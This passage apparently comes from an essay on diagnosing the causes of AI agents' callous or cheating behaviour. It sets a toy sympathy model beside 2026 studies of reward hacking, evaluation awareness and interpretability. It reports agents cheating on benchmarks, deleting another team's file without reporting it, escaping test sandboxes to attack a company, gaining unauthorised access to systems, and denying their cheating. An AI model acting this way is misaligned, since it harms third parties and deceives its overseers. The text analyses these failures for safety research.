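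For the agent that looks away, doubling makes no difference to this theft because the agent never feels the sympathy. But doubling could do damage elsewhere. Suppose an agent comes across a stranger who is already suffering. Watching burdens the agent with 3 points of sympathy. Helping would end the suffering but takes 4 points of effort, and putting the stranger out of mind takes 3.5. The agent keeps watching, because that is the smallest burden.

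If engineers double the agent's sympathy, it loses 6 points by watching. Helping is now better than watching, as the engineers wanted, but looking away is better still, so an agent that used to pay attention to people now ignores them. If the engineers had blocked looking away first, the same change would have made the agent help.

An agent that thinks its victims are fine needs better information, but if the repair makes it believe every report of suffering, it will be easy to exploit. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes notes that if someone cares about your feelings, you have a reason to fake them. He also describes people who misjudge others by assuming everyone likes what they like. An agent that makes this mistake might need to learn about the particular person it is dealing with more than about suffering in general.

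Faults can also combine. Suppose an agent doesn't register people, and would treat them as enemies if it did. The theft is worth 2 points, and all five tests indicate a faulty detector. When the engineers repair the detector, the enemy setting takes effect, the theft becomes worth 5 points, and the agent begins to enjoy hurting people. Five faults can occur in 31 combinations, so engineers would have to rerun every test after each repair.

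The faults may not be fully separate. An agent might stop registering certain people because registering them was unpleasant. Byrnes suggests in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that people do something similar, shutting others out when that feels better. The agent would then look like one with a narrow detector, but widening the detector wouldn't fix the problem for long, because the agent would still have a motive to shut people out.

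### Why a cheating rate doesn't identify a cause

Researchers already measure misconduct in AI agents, which today are mostly language models that carry out tasks with software tools. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One benchmark in the tracker covers reward hacking, which means cheating to get a good score without doing the task properly. A model's reward hacking rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

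Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that among 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash most, at 62.8%. These rates would help a company choose an agent, but an engineer trying to repair Gemini 3.8 Flash would need to know much more.

The benchmark counts several kinds of behaviour as cheating, including tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

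The agent may have deleted the file without checking whether anyone needed it. It may have assumed that the other team had a copy, or it may have known they would lose their work and given that loss no weight. Each of these would add the same amount to its cheating rate. To tell these explanations apart, a tester could put the team's name on the file, then add a note that no other copy exists, and see which change, if either, stops the deletion.

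Averaging also hides how cheating varies between scenarios. Two models could both cheat in 20% of runs, one occasionally in every scenario and the other every time in five scenarios and never in the other 20. The second model probably has a specific problem that a tester could find by comparing the two sets of scenarios. Gray Swan publishes its results for each test environment, so engineers can at least start looking for such patterns.

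An agent's rate of cheating can also depend heavily on its surroundings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the work had been accepted.

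A belief that cheating was allowed can't be the whole explanation for the agents' behaviour. When Vaid changed only the label on the teammate's cheat, nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", but most also copied one labelled "rejected". The effect also carried over to a different problem, again with nothing in the record. There, the cheating rate was 70% among agents who had already come across an accepted cheat and 32% among those whose earlier record had been empty.

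This is much closer to a diagnosis than a league table is, because Vaid changed one thing and measured the result. But it identifies a cause outside the agents, and we still don't know what the example changed inside them. They may have learned a trick they hadn't thought of, or come to see cheating as the normal way to work. Testers could describe the trick without suggesting that a teammate had used it. If agents then cheated just as often, knowing the trick would be enough to explain the effect.

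*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) uses a related design for coding tasks. Human inspectors and AI judges can both miss cheating, so the benchmark plants loopholes whose use a program can detect. It also varies how much the instructions reveal about each loophole. If an agent stops cheating only when the instructions describe the exact trick, it has probably learned to avoid that trick without learning to do what the user wants.

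### Whether small offences predict large ones

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such cheating is a warning about settings where more is at stake. Some evidence supports this view. Faisal describes research published in August 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. In that research, models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

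In the worked example, the predicted response to a victim with more to lose depends on the agent's fault. The weakly aroused agent stops stealing, the hostile one becomes much keener to steal, and the others steal as before. An engineer couldn't tell from a record of small thefts which of these to expect. The safe assumption is that the agent will keep stealing, but the engineer should test this by raising the harm and the payoff separately.

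A case from July 2026 also shows why the motive matters. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the agents were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on the test, rather than looking for money or blackmail material.

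This looks like harm done to gain a score, with no sign of hostility. If so, the agents would have left Hugging Face alone if there had been no score to gain. They could still have been indifferent to the company, mistaken about the damage, or too absorbed in the task to consider it.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases, after an error in setting up a test gave them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

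A model that reasons its way to a convenient conclusion is like the agent in the example that thinks its victim is fine, except that the model has a motive to think so. A model that is willing to do harm is more like the weakly aroused agent. Suppose a model has decided that a company's server is only part of an exercise. Testers could tell it that the server is real. If it stops, the false belief was probably the main cause of its behaviour. If it continues, it either doesn't care or has found another excuse, and the testers would need to read its reasoning to find out which.

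### Reading a model's internal states

Asking an agent why it cheated is the easiest test, but it is unreliable because the agent may not admit that it cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes tests of five models by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. All five cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most didn't admit it when asked. Psychologists have the same problem with teenagers who report far fewer behaviour problems in themselves than their parents report in them.

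Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, but that text is becoming a less complete record of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

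Lindsey works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. His team at Anthropic used to aim mainly for a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but it now gives more attention to finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting bad intentions that a model doesn't state. Lindsey says investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which features of the situation drove its decision. Investigators need tests like the five above to identify those features, and a way to read the model's internal states to find out what it was "thinking".

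One such method translates a model's internal states into English. The state at any moment is a long list of numbers, called activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the activations in words and another copy to recover them from the description. If the second copy succeeds, the description must have captured much of the information in them.

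The team then gave the method to AI agents trying to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately made misbehave. These agents did better than agents without it. But the training rewards descriptions from which the numbers can be recovered, and doesn't directly reward true ones, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. An engineer who reads "the victim will be fine" in such a description should still run the test in which someone tells the agent that the victim won't be fine.

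A narrower method is to look for the internal sign of one behaviour. Goodfire, an interpretability company, found a clear signal that accompanies reward hacking and built simple detectors for it, which could catch cheating as it happens. The signal makes it less likely that the models cheat purely because they don't recognise what they are doing. But it doesn't explain why they go ahead, just as Adam's knowing that he is lying to his neighbour doesn't explain why he lies.

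The internal states most relevant to diagnosing callousness would be those that work like emotions. Anthropic researchers found representations of emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 and concluded that it has "functional emotions". Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, only partly agrees. In animals, emotions help interpret a situation and then reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation to deal with it. Claude's representations do some of the interpreting and affect what the model writes, but Gross sees no sign of the wider reorganisation.

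This matters for the comparison with the circuit, where arousal does the second kind of job by making everything about an important person count for more. If Gross is right, an engineer shouldn't expect to find weak arousal in Claude, because Claude may have no arousal at all.

Researchers can test whether a model's representation of desperation contributes to misconduct by strengthening or weakening it while the model works and counting how often the model cheats. If the model cheated more when they strengthened it, desperation would be one cause of its cheating. That wouldn't show that the model was callous, since a desperate agent might well hurt people it cared about. To test for callousness, researchers would do better to alter the model's representation of the victim's distress and check whether the model still did the harm.

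### Objections to diagnosing machines this way

The most basic objection is that a language model has no sympathy circuit. Nobody wrote a friend-or-enemy setting into Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra, and g, s, a and v may not correspond to anything inside them. A model could also do harm for reasons that aren't in the table, for instance because its instructions seemed to require it.

This is a good reason not to say that a particular model has "weak arousal" or "primary psychopathy". It is less of a problem for the tests. Removing a payoff or stating a victim's feelings can show what a model's behaviour depends on, whatever produces it, much as Vaid learned something about exposure to cheating without a theory of how the agents worked internally. But engineers can no longer tell from the test result what to repair. In the example, an agent that stops when someone tells it about the suffering needs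 better information, whereas a language model might stop because the sentence cued a rule.

Developers may also be able to fix bad behaviour without diagnosing its cause. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained other models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. It found a fix for each without making the models less capable. If engineers can do this easily, they may not care which part was at fault.

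Claude worked on one failure at a time and measured success by that failure's benchmarks. A better score could mean that the cause is gone, or that the model now recognises that kind of question. In the worked example, engineers could train the hostile agent never to touch savings accounts. It would then score perfectly on theft, but it would still accept a loss to hurt the victim in some other way.

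The hardest objection to answer is that agents may behave differently when they know someone is testing them. Suppose each of the five callous agents expects to lose 6 points if engineers catch it stealing. The theft is then worth −1 to the hostile agent and about −4 to the rest, so none of them steal until they think nobody is watching.

Suspecting a test can also make the working agent look callous. If it decides that the victim is only a character in a test, it has no reason to think anyone is suffering, so it sets v to 0 and takes the money. It then behaves exactly like the agent that wrongly thinks its victim is fine.

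While checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found moments when the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Engineers could use such readings of an agent's unstated beliefs to set aside tests it has recognised as tests, or to compare its behaviour when it is suspicious with its behaviour when it isn't. But they would be relying on the readings to detect what the agent doesn't reveal, and Lindsey describes improving and evaluating such methods as increasingly urgent.
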